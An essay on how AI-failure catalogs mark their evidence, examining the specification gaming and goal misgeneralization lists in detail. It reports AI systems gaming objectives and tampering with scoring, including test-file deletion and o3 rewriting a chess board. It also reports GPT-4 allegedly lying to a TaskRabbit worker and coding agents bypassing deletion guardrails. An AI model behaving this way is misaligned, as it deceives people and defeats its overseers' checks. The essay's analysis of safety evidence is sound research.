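# How catalogs of AI risks and failures mark what has happened and what is only expected

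## What an entry in a catalog can tell a reader about its evidence

A catalog of AI failures is a public, maintained collection of entries. An entry is one record in it, usually a title, a short description and some pointer to where the description came from. Five such collections differ a good deal in what they hold:

- *Specification Gaming Examples* lists cases in which a system satisfied its stated objective without achieving what its designer intended, such as a boat-racing agent that circles the same targets and never finishes the race.
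- A companion list of goal misgeneralization examples covers trained systems that competently pursue a wrong goal in new situations, although their training rewarded the right behavior.
- The AI Incident Database holds public reports, many of them news stories, of alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part.
- The MIT AI Risk Repository, the subject of a paper by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), *The AI Risk Repository*, held 1,725 risks from 74 documents by March 2026.
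- MITRE ATLAS, kept by the US nonprofit MITRE, describes techniques for attacking AI systems.

Out of context, an entry from one catalog can look much like an entry from another. "AI agent deletes files against instructions" could describe something that happened to a company last spring, a test result, a story somebody posted, or a worry about next year's products. An evidential label is anything attached to the entry that shows which of these it describes.

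### Anecdote, experiment, real-world event, speculation

An anecdote is someone's account of something that happened, without enough detail for others to check or repeat it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses a famous one, in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker through the errand service TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind.

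An experiment is a result that someone produced under test conditions and described well enough for others to try to repeat it. In one experiment, which Summerfield and colleagues also discuss, researchers had AI models play chess against Stockfish, a strong chess program, and OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.

A real-world event is one that happened outside any test, where people were using an AI system or living with its effects. For example, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a case in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm.

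Speculation is a description of a failure that nobody reports having seen, such as a forecast or a thought experiment. One example is the warning in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) that AI agents could one day covertly pursue their own goals in military settings.

These four categories can overlap, because "anecdote" and "experiment" describe how good an account is, while "real-world event" describes where the thing took place. The TaskRabbit story came out of a test, but it is still an anecdote because the prompts and the transcript are not public. Many real-world events also reach the public as anecdotes, for example as a screenshot with a caption. Anecdotes also vary in reliability. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand, fact-checked accounts from the researchers who ran the programs, which are much stronger evidence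 than a third-hand story.

A single document can also make more than one kind of claim. A few words before the military warning, Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe coding agents that got around guardrails against deleting files and destroyed important ones. Anyone compiling a catalog from that paper would have to separate this report from the warning.

### Five questions inside "observed"

The obvious label has two values, as in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which marks a risk "observed" if someone has already observed it and "anticipated" if further work must show that it occurs in the real world. This is much better than no label, but it is unclear which value fits a solid laboratory result, because someone has observed it and further work must still show that it occurs in the real world.

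The term "observed" is unclear because it combines several questions: whether the failure happened, in what setting, who says it happened, whether anyone can repeat it, and how often it happens.

A catalog entry can describe something between a harm that has happened and one that is only expected. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a sequence that starts with a hazard, which is a condition of the system itself. The hazard becomes a situation when it meets an outside environment. A situation can lead to a near miss, which could have caused harm, or to a harm event, which did. For example, researchers who show that small changes to a street sign fool an image classifier have observed a hazard. The AI Incident Database uses a headline about that finding as an example of something that is not an incident, because nobody had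 yet exploited the weakness.

Setting matters because a model may behave differently in ordinary use than in a test. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation in models released up to mid-2025. They assessed whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the full scope of the property, and whether its findings would hold in deployment. No study scored high on deployment. They concluded overall that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of loss of control.

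Still, behaviors seen in tests can later appear in real use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 and found several behaviors in real use that researchers had previously reported only from experiments. If a catalog had correctly labeled one of these behaviors "laboratory only" in the summer of 2025, the label would have been wrong by the following spring, so labels like this need a date.

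The TaskRabbit story shows why it matters who is giving the account. Summerfield and colleagues point out that people who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, because the model could not. Someone who read the story in a newspaper article about AI destroying humanity would have had little reason to suspect either fact. Going back to the original document only partly solves this problem. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, note that an institution's own account can be authoritative about what it did but self-protective about who was to blame.

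Summerfield and colleagues draw a lesson about repetition from the 1970s, when several researchers believed they were teaching apes to use language. The chimpanzee Washoe famously signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented and counted every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without knowing it. An anecdote can show that a behavior is possible, which is useful if the worry is about worst cases, but it cannot show whether the behavior is a tendency or a fluke. The test of repetition has a limit, though, because some real events, such as the Dutch benefits scandal, cannot be rerun.

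Frequency is the hardest of the five. A rate needs a count of harms and a measure of exposure, such as how many people used the system or how many decisions it made. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that for most kinds of AI harm the exposure data either do not exist or are not public, and it accepts "we cannot estimate this even to an order of magnitude" as a legitimate finding. Shaffer Shane and colleagues identified 698 incidents in 183,420 transcripts, or about 0.4%. That figure is not a rate for AI conversations in general, because they gathered the posts by searching for words about AI and about scheming, so the posts were already likely to contain a complaint. The 74% from the chess experiment is a proper rate, but for a situation few users will ever create.

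### One invented entry

Suppose a catalog has an entry titled "Airline refund assistant closes complaints unanswered to raise its score". The airline, the assistant and everything else about this case are made up. Three quite different things could lie behind the title:

- A passenger posts that the assistant closed her complaint and cost her $400. The airline does not comment.
- A university team gives the same assistant 1,000 fictional complaints. It closes 300 of them without an answer. The team publishes its prompts and code, and a second team gets nearly the same number.
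- An essayist predicts that airlines will soon have this problem.

| Question | Passenger's post | University test | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen at all? | Allegedly | Yes | No |
| In what setting? | Real use | Test | None |
| Who says so? | One customer | Two research teams | The essayist, as a forecast |
| Can anyone repeat it? | Not from the post alone | Yes | There is nothing to repeat |
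| How often does it happen? | Unknown | 300 times in 1,000 test complaints; unknown in real use | Unknown |

The university result is far better established than the passenger's story, but it harmed nobody, while the story, if true, describes a real loss. A single scale from weak to strong can't rank them correctly, because the story has the advantage of a real-world setting and the university result is stronger in nearly every other respect.

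One answer can also change without the others. If the airline admits the passenger is right, the event is no longer just alleged, but the admission doesn't show how often such events happen. The passenger would still have lost $400 even if the second university team had failed to get the same result.

### Where a catalog can put the answers

Few people read a catalog from end to end. They see a count on a slide or a title in search results, so what they can learn about the evidence depends on where the editors put that information.

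A reader can learn something about an entry's evidence from the catalog's admission rule, the test an item must pass to enter. Atherton and McGregor tell editors of the AI Incident Database to presume against thought experiments and forecasts that involve no event. If editors followed this rule, each incident in the database's count stands for an alleged event. The MIT AI Risk Repository has a different kind of rule. Slattery and colleagues took risks from published classifications and defined a risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", so the figure of 1,725 counts descriptions of what could go wrong. Both counts are sound, but comparing them would be meaningless because one counts alleged events and the other counts possibilities.

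An admission rule may also have little to do with evidence. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the specification gaming list, calls for behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". This rule concerns what the system did and doesn't specify what evidence is needed to show it. The rule is also on a separate page, so a reader looking at a single entry's title will probably never see it.

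A second option is a field on each entry, filled in from a fixed set of values. MITRE added one to ATLAS in September 2025. Each attack technique now has a "maturity" value, ranging from a research result to use in a real attack (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). Cunningham (2026) reports that ATLAS also has a filter for this value. A field is the only one of these devices that lets a reader break down a total and see how many entries rest on real attacks. Someone who reads only the titles gets little from it unless the value appears beside them. A single field also can't hold the five answers that the invented airline entry needed.

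Atherton and McGregor ask for "allegedly" or "reportedly" in an entry's title when the facts rest on a claim or a pending lawsuit, and for a plain statement when a court or regulator has made a finding. Unlike a catalog's fields and rules, these adverbs stay with the title when somebody pastes it into an email. They are lost when entries are counted, because an alleged event and a proven one each add one to the total. They are also imprecise, since "reportedly" could cover a careful newspaper investigation or a complaint from a single angry customer.

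A reader who follows an entry's link to its source can in principle answer all five questions. *Specification Gaming Examples* has separate columns for the original source and for the place where the compilers found the case, which helps readers avoid mistaking a retelling for the original. But links don't help people who read only counts or titles. Readers who do follow them learn only what the source contains, and for the TaskRabbit story the links lead back only to a document without a transcript.

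### Two uses that need different entries

An insurer pricing a policy for a company's chatbot needs to estimate what current systems do. Only observed cases help with that, and cases from real use help most. If the insurer counts forecasts as observed cases, it will charge for failures that have never occurred. Laboratory results belong in a separate category, as evidence of what a system can do under certain conditions.

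A government office writing an emergency plan has to prepare for failures nobody has seen, and a catalog that lists only past events will leave those out. The office may also be unable to wait for better evidence. Uuk and colleagues argue that for the most dangerous properties, responsible research practices may rule out collecting realistic evidence, because doing so would mean letting the dangerous thing happen. They conclude that weak evidence does not justify inaction.

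Summerfield and colleagues object to one version of this argument, in which people accept any kind of data as evidence because the stakes are so high. They say that judging evidence by how bad the outcome would be invites groupthink and confirmation bias. The two positions are compatible if the office records its judgments of severity and evidence separately in each entry. It can then decide that a frightening possibility deserves a plan and still record the evidence as thin. With a severity score alone, readers could not tell whether "critical" meant that something terrible had happened or that someone had imagined it.

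## The specification gaming examples list: real cases with unequal sources

In the boat racing video game CoastRunners, most players take the goal to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training an agent on that score using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and comes to favor those that raise a number called the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

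The learning algorithm worked, but OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. This gap between the stated objective and the intended one makes the case specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that whether such behavior is a problem depends on the task. A researcher who uses Atari games to compare learning algorithms can take an exploited loophole as a good sign, but it is a problem for someone who wants a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. In the Lego experiment, the agent earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it.

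Krakovna and colleagues trace the boat's circling to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent bonuses on the way to a goal. In OpenAI's account, the targets were part of the game's own scoring, not a bonus the trainers added, but the arithmetic is the same. Shaping is safe if the bonus for moving from position *s* to position *s′* is Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where Φ is a number assigned to each position, such as its closeness to the finish. If we ignore the discount that learning algorithms usually apply to later rewards, the bonuses for going in a circle then add up to zero, because the agent ends where it began. Targets that reappear break this rule because the agent scores again on every lap. Another entry on the list, a bicycle-riding agent from 1998, was trained with a scheme that also broke the rule. The agent earned a bonus for getting closer to its goal and lost nothing for moving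 away, so it learned to ride in circles around the goal.

### Thirty examples and ten hours

By 2018 several people were keeping their own collections of such cases. In April of that year Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, merged the collections of Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others into one spreadsheet of 30 examples and put up a public form for submitting more. The form had brought in about 20 new examples by the time she wrote a retrospective on the list for a community vote on the best posts of 2018, whose results came out in January 2020. In April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60.

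According to the retrospective, the list took only about ten hours of work in all. Other people had found and summarized the cases. Krakovna put them into a common format, shortened or clarified some of the summaries, and used the "clear hack" test from her original post to decide whether each case was specification gaming or only a surprising solution.

Krakovna does not say that she reran anything, asked anyone for code, or looked for a second team that had seen the same behavior. Ten hours over about 50 entries comes to about 12 minutes each, which is enough time to skim a paper and watch a clip but far too little to retrain a walking robot. An entry on the list therefore means that Krakovna judged the behavior to be gaming based on someone's description of it.

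The list seems to apply even its gaming test loosely in places. One entry concerns the space game Elite Dangerous, whose computer-controlled ships began attacking players with overpowered weapons. The entry quotes an explanation that a networking issue had apparently let the ships merge the properties of different weapons. This is a bug, but the entry mentions no objective that the ships could have been gaming.

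### What the columns hold

The spreadsheet has eight columns: title, description, video or image, authors, original source, a link to the original source, source or credit, and a link for the credit. A row at the top points to the submission form and to the companion list on goal misgeneralization.

The original-source column matters most for judging evidence. Readers who recognize the titles can see whether a case comes from a journal, a company's blog or a tweet. The credit column is for where the compilers found a case, but it often holds only a person's name. The authors column gives a name and a year, though for some entries the name is a pseudonym or a news outlet.

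In a copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* that was online by April 2024, only 28 of the 62 entries have a video or image. A clip is good evidence that something happened at least once, but it can't show how many training runs the researchers did before they got it.

The description column gives information about the evidence only where a compiler added a warning. In one entry, an agent playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge exploits a flaw to make a key reappear, and a note in parentheses adds that this may be an intended feature of the game. Most entries have no such note. The list has no column for the type of source, whether anyone has repeated the result, or how often the behavior occurred. Later versions have fields for the intended goal and the misspecified goal, but these describe the failure rather than the evidence for it.

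### Where the 62 entries come from

The copy with 62 entries is undated, and its newest case is from 2021. The breakdown below groups the entries by what appears in the original-source column.

| Original source | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | 44 | Lego block flipped over instead of stacked |
| Research laboratory's post | 5 | Boat race |
| Personal post | 10 | Roomba that drove backwards |
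| Secondhand report | 3 | Superweapons in Elite Dangerous |

An entry counts as a paper if the column names one, even if the link goes to a blog post about the paper. The laboratory posts come from OpenAI and from Berkeley's AI research group. The personal posts are videos, developers' blogs, a set of slides, a bug report on GitHub, and a comment on the forum Hacker News. The secondhand reports are journalists' accounts of other people's systems.

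About 71% of the entries cite a paper, but the cited paper doesn't always report its own experiment. One entry describes a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it as fast as possible. The list cites a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues, who were passing on what two other researchers, David Andre and Astro Teller, had seen.

The list's source column can also make the evidence look weaker than it is. For both entries about Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat built around 1980, the list gives a magazine-style article by a journalist as the original source. But Lenat himself described one of the two behaviors in a 1983 paper, which Gwern Branwen cites in the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

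### A boat, a vacuum cleaner and some mushrooms

There is little reason to doubt that the boat race happened. Two named researchers trained the agent themselves, on a game that others could obtain, and published a video and a comparison with human scores. However, OpenAI published the case as a blog post with no methods section, and did not report how many training runs ended in the lagoon or how many people the human average was based on. The AI Incident Database also lists the boat race, as incident 65, and gives its timing as "post-deployment", although the database is supposed to exclude failures that occur only in tests.

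The only source for the Roomba example is a Twitter post by someone using the name Custard Smingleigh, who described connecting a neural network to their robot vacuum cleaner and setting up rewards to encourage speed and discourage hitting the bumper sensors. They reported that the machine learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back. They gave no video, code or training time.

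The story also reached the list through a Tumblr blog. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes the same post with the model number, a Roomba 650, which is missing from the list's quotation. The difference is trivial, but it means that at least one of the quotations is not verbatim and that the text changed within a few retellings.

The Roomba story is plausible, though it rests on one stranger's word. The mechanism is the same one that sent the boat into the lagoon, and anyone can check where a Roomba's bumpers are. If the story is true, it is one of the few entries about a physical machine in somebody's home, on a list made up mostly of simulators and video games.

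The third case comes from a 2015 article in *PLOS Computational Biology*, a peer-reviewed journal. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying how neural networks can learn new things without forgetting old ones. They evolved networks that had to learn, within a single lifetime, which foods were safe and which were poisonous. The researchers reshuffled which foods were safe every generation so that the networks could not inherit the answers. Some networks scored very well even though they had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their sensor input.

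All three researchers are among the co-authors of *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which explains the trick. The experiment had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network needed only to reverse whatever had worked last time. When the researchers randomized the order, the behavior stopped. This case is much stronger than the Roomba case because the researchers tested their proposed cause by removing it.

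The list's summary, however, differs from this account. It describes networks that classify edible and poisonous mushrooms and fail to learn any features of "the input images". In the researchers' version, the foods included apples as well as mushrooms, and the task was to learn from reward and punishment, not to sort pictures. These errors would not badly mislead anyone, but they show that an entry can link to a strong source and still describe it inaccurately.

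### Testimony from the people who were there

Fourteen of the list's 62 entries cite or credit *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In digital evolution, programs copy candidate solutions, vary them at random and keep those that score best on a fitness function. Surprises are common in this work but rarely reach print. A researcher who finds that evolution has exploited a bug usually fixes the bug and starts again, and the episode survives as a story told at conferences. Joel Lehman and his co-organizers worried that such stories are prone to "error and outright loss".

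*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects 32 anecdotes representing the work of more than 50 researchers. They were chosen from 90 submissions to a call sent to the field's mailing lists. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so a person who was in a position to know has put their name to each story.

The stories in the 2018 collection are still testimony. One that became an entry on the list goes back to a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, where students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program had evolved to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to expand their model of the board to include that move, so they crashed and lost. Risto Miikkulainen, who taught the class, is a co-author of the collection. The list gives the collection as the original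 source, so this entry is one of the 44 "papers", but the paper contains a recollection written two decades later. The same is true of an entry in which an algorithm searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at a single point.

The organizers describe the collection as "greatest hits". It can't be used to estimate how often such things happen, because researchers sent in their surprises and the organizers picked the best third or so. The organizers say that a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select for and what they actually selected for is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises its practitioners. This is an informed opinion, but it isn't based on a count.

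### The tank that probably never was

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* began as a search for the source of a story that many people in AI have heard in a lecture. In the story, Army researchers train a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. All the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network learns to recognize the weather instead. It does perfectly at first, then fails on new pictures.

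Branwen collected versions of the tank story published from 1992 onwards and found that nearly every detail varies. Depending on the version, the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, the telltale feature is clouds, shadows or how the film was developed, and the events take place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War. No version leads back to a primary source.

The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that some fifty years earlier, at a talk about a network that detected tanks, he had stood up to suggest that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen found no sign that anyone ever showed Fredkin was right. The published research that best fits the story used a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, so the system probably could not have failed in this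 way.

The most useful part of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* for catalog compilers is its account of how people dropped the warnings that the story might not be true when they retold it. In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduced the story as "the legend of" an early application of neural networks. Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that same year in almost the same words, but left out "legend".

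A later case has a different problem, because a retelling misstated the purpose of a real experiment. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to test whether people would notice. By the following summer, a writer was describing it as a network that had accidentally learned the wrong thing.

Branwen argues that people should stop telling the tank story, even as a useful fiction, and offers a long section of alternatives. Krakovna's list drew on that section and credits Branwen for ten of its 62 entries. The tank story is not on the list and would not belong there even if it were true, because it is about biased data, not a badly chosen objective.

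Some of the alternatives also have weak sources. Three come from Alex Irpan, who says that they are secondhand and that he has seen no videos of them. Another, about a planning program for a Mars mission whose best plan was to kill two thirds of the crew, is attributed only to a username. None of these four is in the 62-entry copy. Krakovna may have filtered them out, or nobody may have sent them in; she mentions no rule about sources.

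If the list was filtered, at least one odd case got through. A 2013 Hacker News comment describes an evolved image classifier that inferred labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive. The case reached the list through Branwen's essay, which also disputes the tank story, another poorly sourced account of an image classifier using a shortcut. Unlike the tank story, the comment at least has a date and a named source.

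### Does it matter that the rows look alike?

The boat, the Roomba and the mushrooms each take up one row in the spreadsheet, in the same type, so anecdotes and experiments both appear as "examples". This can make readers too confident in the anecdotes. One reader who praised the list wrote that before it existed, they would bring up an example in conversation without being sure that it had really happened. Afterwards they had a stock of examples that they knew had happened. That confidence is justified for the mushrooms but not for the Roomba, at least not yet.

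The list is defensible because each of its 62 entries links to an original source, so readers can find out in a few seconds if that source is a tweet. The tank story was retold for a quarter of a century without such a source. Readers can't use the link to check a tweet that has been deleted, however.

The better defense is that the list is meant to show how varied specification gaming is. Krakovna had noticed that people who hear a single case tend to answer that one can just close the loophole. Any one loophole looks obvious in hindsight, but fifty of them, in robots, circuits and Atari games, make it much harder to believe that a designer could have foreseen them all. Without the 13 personal posts and secondhand reports, 49 cases remain, and they support this argument just as well.

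The list can't be used to estimate how often specification gaming occurs, because nobody has counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened, and no one would submit an uneventful run. The 62 cases are the ones that people found worth submitting and that Krakovna accepted.

On balance, the defense works for the list as a whole but not for a single row. A speaker can safely cite the list to show that researchers have documented dozens of different ways for AI systems to game their objectives. The Roomba case isn't well enough supported to put on a slide as an established result, and the list has no warning about this. Adding one column with four values, like those in the table above, would fix most of the problem.

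Some misunderstandings would remain, because "real" can mean either that something happened or that it happened outside research. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief for policymakers from a research center at Georgetown University, offers "real-world examples", and its cases include the boat race and the tic-tac-toe tournament. Both happened, and the brief places them in research settings, but a policymaker reading quickly could still think that a physical boat had gone round in circles.

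### Gaming the reward and seizing it

In her retrospective, Krakovna also used the list to separate two kinds of failure. Reward gaming happens when the designers chose the wrong reward function, as with the boat race. Reward tampering happens when they implemented the function incorrectly, or when the function is part of the environment and the agent can affect it. Her example of tampering was an agent that came across a bug while playing the Atari game Q\*bert. The platforms started to blink, the game did not advance to the next round, and the score climbed to nearly a million.

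She added that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of the reward channel itself, the path by which the score reaches the learner, probably, she thought, because agents at the time had too few actions available. In April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues still described this as something that could happen if a very advanced system took over the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value. They had also narrowed "tampering" to mean interfering with the place where the objective is stored, whether in a computer or in a person's head, and they put exploiting a simulator bug in a separate class. The Q\*bert case fit the earlier definition of tampering but probably doesn't fit this one.

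Two much older entries on the list come close to what Krakovna said was missing. GenProg repairs other programs by evolving patches for them. In one experiment, it scored each patch by comparing the repaired program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that one patch deleted those files, and that the test then gave perfect scores to that patch and the others because there was nothing left to compare against.

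The other is Eurisko, whose rules of thumb earned credit for valuable discoveries. One rule began listing itself as the author of discoveries that other rules had made, and Lenat had to protect the core of the program from such edits. Both systems altered the records from which code computed the reward signal but didn't control the signal directly, so whether they count depends on how strict the definition is.

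Since then, the set of available actions has become much larger. A language model working as an agent can run commands and edit files, including the files that determine whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in its chess games against Stockfish, which is tampering under Krakovna's first definition. This fits well with her explanation that a system with more ways to act on its surroundings may also act on the scorekeeping. It doesn't quite count as seizing a reward channel, because o3 was not being trained during those games and had no reward signal to seize.

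Since late 2024, researchers have published many other cases of specification gaming by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of this work also measures how often gaming happens, which the list could not do. In tests on a purpose-built set of tasks, reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate, and larger reasoning budgets raised it slightly further. Countermeasures applied when the model was in use lowered the rate, but not to zero. Anyone who repeats Krakovna's remark that there are no real examples should therefore give its date and say which definition of tampering it relies on.

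### Is anyone still keeping it up?

The spreadsheet does not record when entries were added, so its upkeep is hard to follow. It was still growing in 2023, because a version later than the 62-entry copy includes two entries about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became public that February. In one, the chatbot tried to convince a user that December 16, 2022 was still in the future. It is hard to see what objective the chatbot was gaming. It is uncertain whether Krakovna or anyone else maintains the list in late 2026. People still use it, though, and new posts linked to *Specification gaming examples in AI* in February, March and July 2026.

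## The goal misgeneralization examples: experiments, cases found by chance and declared hypotheticals

The boat in CoastRunners went in circles because OpenAI had rewarded the wrong thing. A system can also learn the wrong goal when its designers reward the right thing. In such cases, called goal misgeneralization, the system's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not. In October 2022, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues announced a list of these cases in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, as a companion to *Specification Gaming Examples*, and asked readers to send in more.

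Krakovna uses two questions to tell this failure from its neighbors, in an exercise for the *AGI safety course workbook* by Shah and Krakovna:

| Failure | Incorrect training data? | Acting competently toward a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | No | Yes |
| Capability misgeneralization | No | No |

For an agent that learns by reinforcement, "training data" has to include the rewards, so the boat race belongs in the first row. In capability misgeneralization, the system simply stops performing competently when it meets something new.

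In the exercise, students then classify real cases, and one of the available answers is "It depends (not enough information)". The older list has no such label, although it would suit some of the entries. One quiz case is the Lego block that a robot flipped over instead of stacking. On her slide, Krakovna, who compiled the older list, credits this case to a 2018 bug report, apparently by mistake. The older list gives that report as the source for a different case, in which a robot arm moved a table to get a block into position.

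### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for what they describe as one of the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The coin gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the attempt.

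The agent trained on 100,000 different levels generated by software, because agents that train on too little variety tend to memorize a sequence of moves and fail at anything new. Training ran for 200 million time steps and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

The researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But in these levels the coin is at the right-hand end, so an agent with the goal of getting the coin and one with the goal of going right would have earned the same reward. The reward therefore didn't steer training toward either goal.

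For the test, the researchers put the coin at random reachable spots. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally went past the coin to the end of the level. Several training runs with different random seeds produced the same behavior. For comparison, the slides by Langosco, Koch and colleagues on *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also include a plain loss of ability in CoinRun, which the researchers caused by altering the contrast of the image the agent sees.

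Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels improved the result greatly, and moving it in more of them helped further. They also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the agents that had never trained with a moved coin missed it less often than that, so the coin may have had a weak influence on them. The usual summary of the experiment, that the agent ignores the coin, is therefore slightly too strong.

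The CoinRun failure is about as well supported as any entry in a catalog of AI failures, because the researchers published their code and other people have worked on the same problem. The video page for Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* shows a version in which the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to go for the coin wherever it was. *CoinRun*, by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), reports that an agent using their own algorithm solves the challenge without any new reward information in the changed levels. The failure is therefore real and repeatable, but it depends on the training levels and the learning method, and it happened in a cartoon game where missing the coin causes no harm.

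### Two cases found and three constructed

Shah and colleagues' examples cover a wider range of systems. The table gives the goal each system appeared to pursue, which is the researchers' interpretation of the system's behavior.

| System | Intended goal | Goal apparently pursued | How the case arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in a 3D world, paired with an expert bot | Visit colored spheres in the right order | Follow the other bot | Found in earlier work |
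| Agent in a grid with apples, shields and monsters | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect shields, even with no monsters left | Constructed, with a lot of adjustment |
| Agent that cuts trees and never stops learning | Cut trees at a rate that lets them grow back | Cut trees as fast as possible | Constructed, after a simplification |
| Gopher, a DeepMind language model | Evaluate an expression, asking only for unknown values | Ask at least one question before answering | Constructed, and worked at once |
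| InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Give detailed help, even with a crime | Found |

The sphere case came out of research on cultural transmission, in which one agent learns by watching another. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes dropped out partway through. The learning agent received a positive reward for a correct visit and a negative reward for a wrong one. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a very bad order. The agent followed it even though it could observe the negative rewards it was collecting, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

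The researchers later explained how much work the examples had taken. They described the sphere and InstructGPT cases as found "in the wild", meaning that the behavior had appeared without coaxing. The phrase is a poor one for a catalog to repeat, because it can suggest that a failure happened in real-world use. InstructGPT was a product with users, but the sphere agent ran in a simulator, and someone had to build the anti-expert that led it astray, although nobody had planned the agent's response.

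The monster grid experiment was much less spontaneous. From the start, the researchers wanted an agent trained in short episodes, where shields mattered throughout, to keep gathering shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. At first the agent ran away from the monsters and didn't need shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. At another point it wandered almost at random, perhaps because apples and shields were so close together that planning a route helped little. In the final version, an agent trained in 25-step episodes kept collecting many unnecessary shields in 200-step episodes, while an agent trained in 100-step episodes switched almost entirely to apples once the monsters were gone.

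The researchers planned to include shields in the tree example but removed them because they could not get an agent to learn to collect them. In the version without shields, the agent cut down trees until none were left, but the trees eventually came back and the agent recovered. The Gopher example came from the idea that a system that has to gather information for a task might come to gather it for its own sake. The researchers wrote ten worked examples, each with two unknown values, then gave Gopher expressions with no unknown values, and it still asked questions such as "What's 6?"

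Some attempts were never published. In one, the researchers guessed that a model that summarized news articles might learn to state facts about the world, and would then invent facts when it summarized an essay that had none. The model did sometimes make things up, but its behavior looked more like general oddness than competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

All of this is testimony from the authors, who warned that they were going from memory and had probably got some details wrong. It is still very useful, because readers couldn't tell from the published examples alone that others had been discarded. A constructed case shows that a failure can happen and, if the construction is simple, roughly why, but not how often it would happen to someone who wasn't looking for it. The two found cases are better evidence of frequency, since nobody adjusted the training to produce them, but two cases are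 too few to establish a rate.

*Goal Misgeneralization* labels its video clips of the coin and monster agents "cherry-picked" and points to others that the researchers selected at random. The clips of the sphere agent were all selected at random. Viewers can therefore see both the clearest instance of a behavior and something closer to its usual form, which the older list's video column doesn't offer.

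InstructGPT is the hardest case to classify. It would explain in detail how to rob a grocery store, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. This looks like goal misgeneralization if the labelers, the people who rated answers during training, would have rated the advice poorly. But OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first, and if they would have rated it highly, the model was doing what they rewarded, which is specification gaming. Shah's team asked the InstructGPT researchers, who guessed that some labelers would have scored such answers high and others low.

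The paper suggests asking how the labelers would have rated a polite refusal. If they would have preferred it, the case is goal misgeneralization. The test is reasonable, but nobody gave those ratings, so for now the entry should be Krakovna's "It depends".

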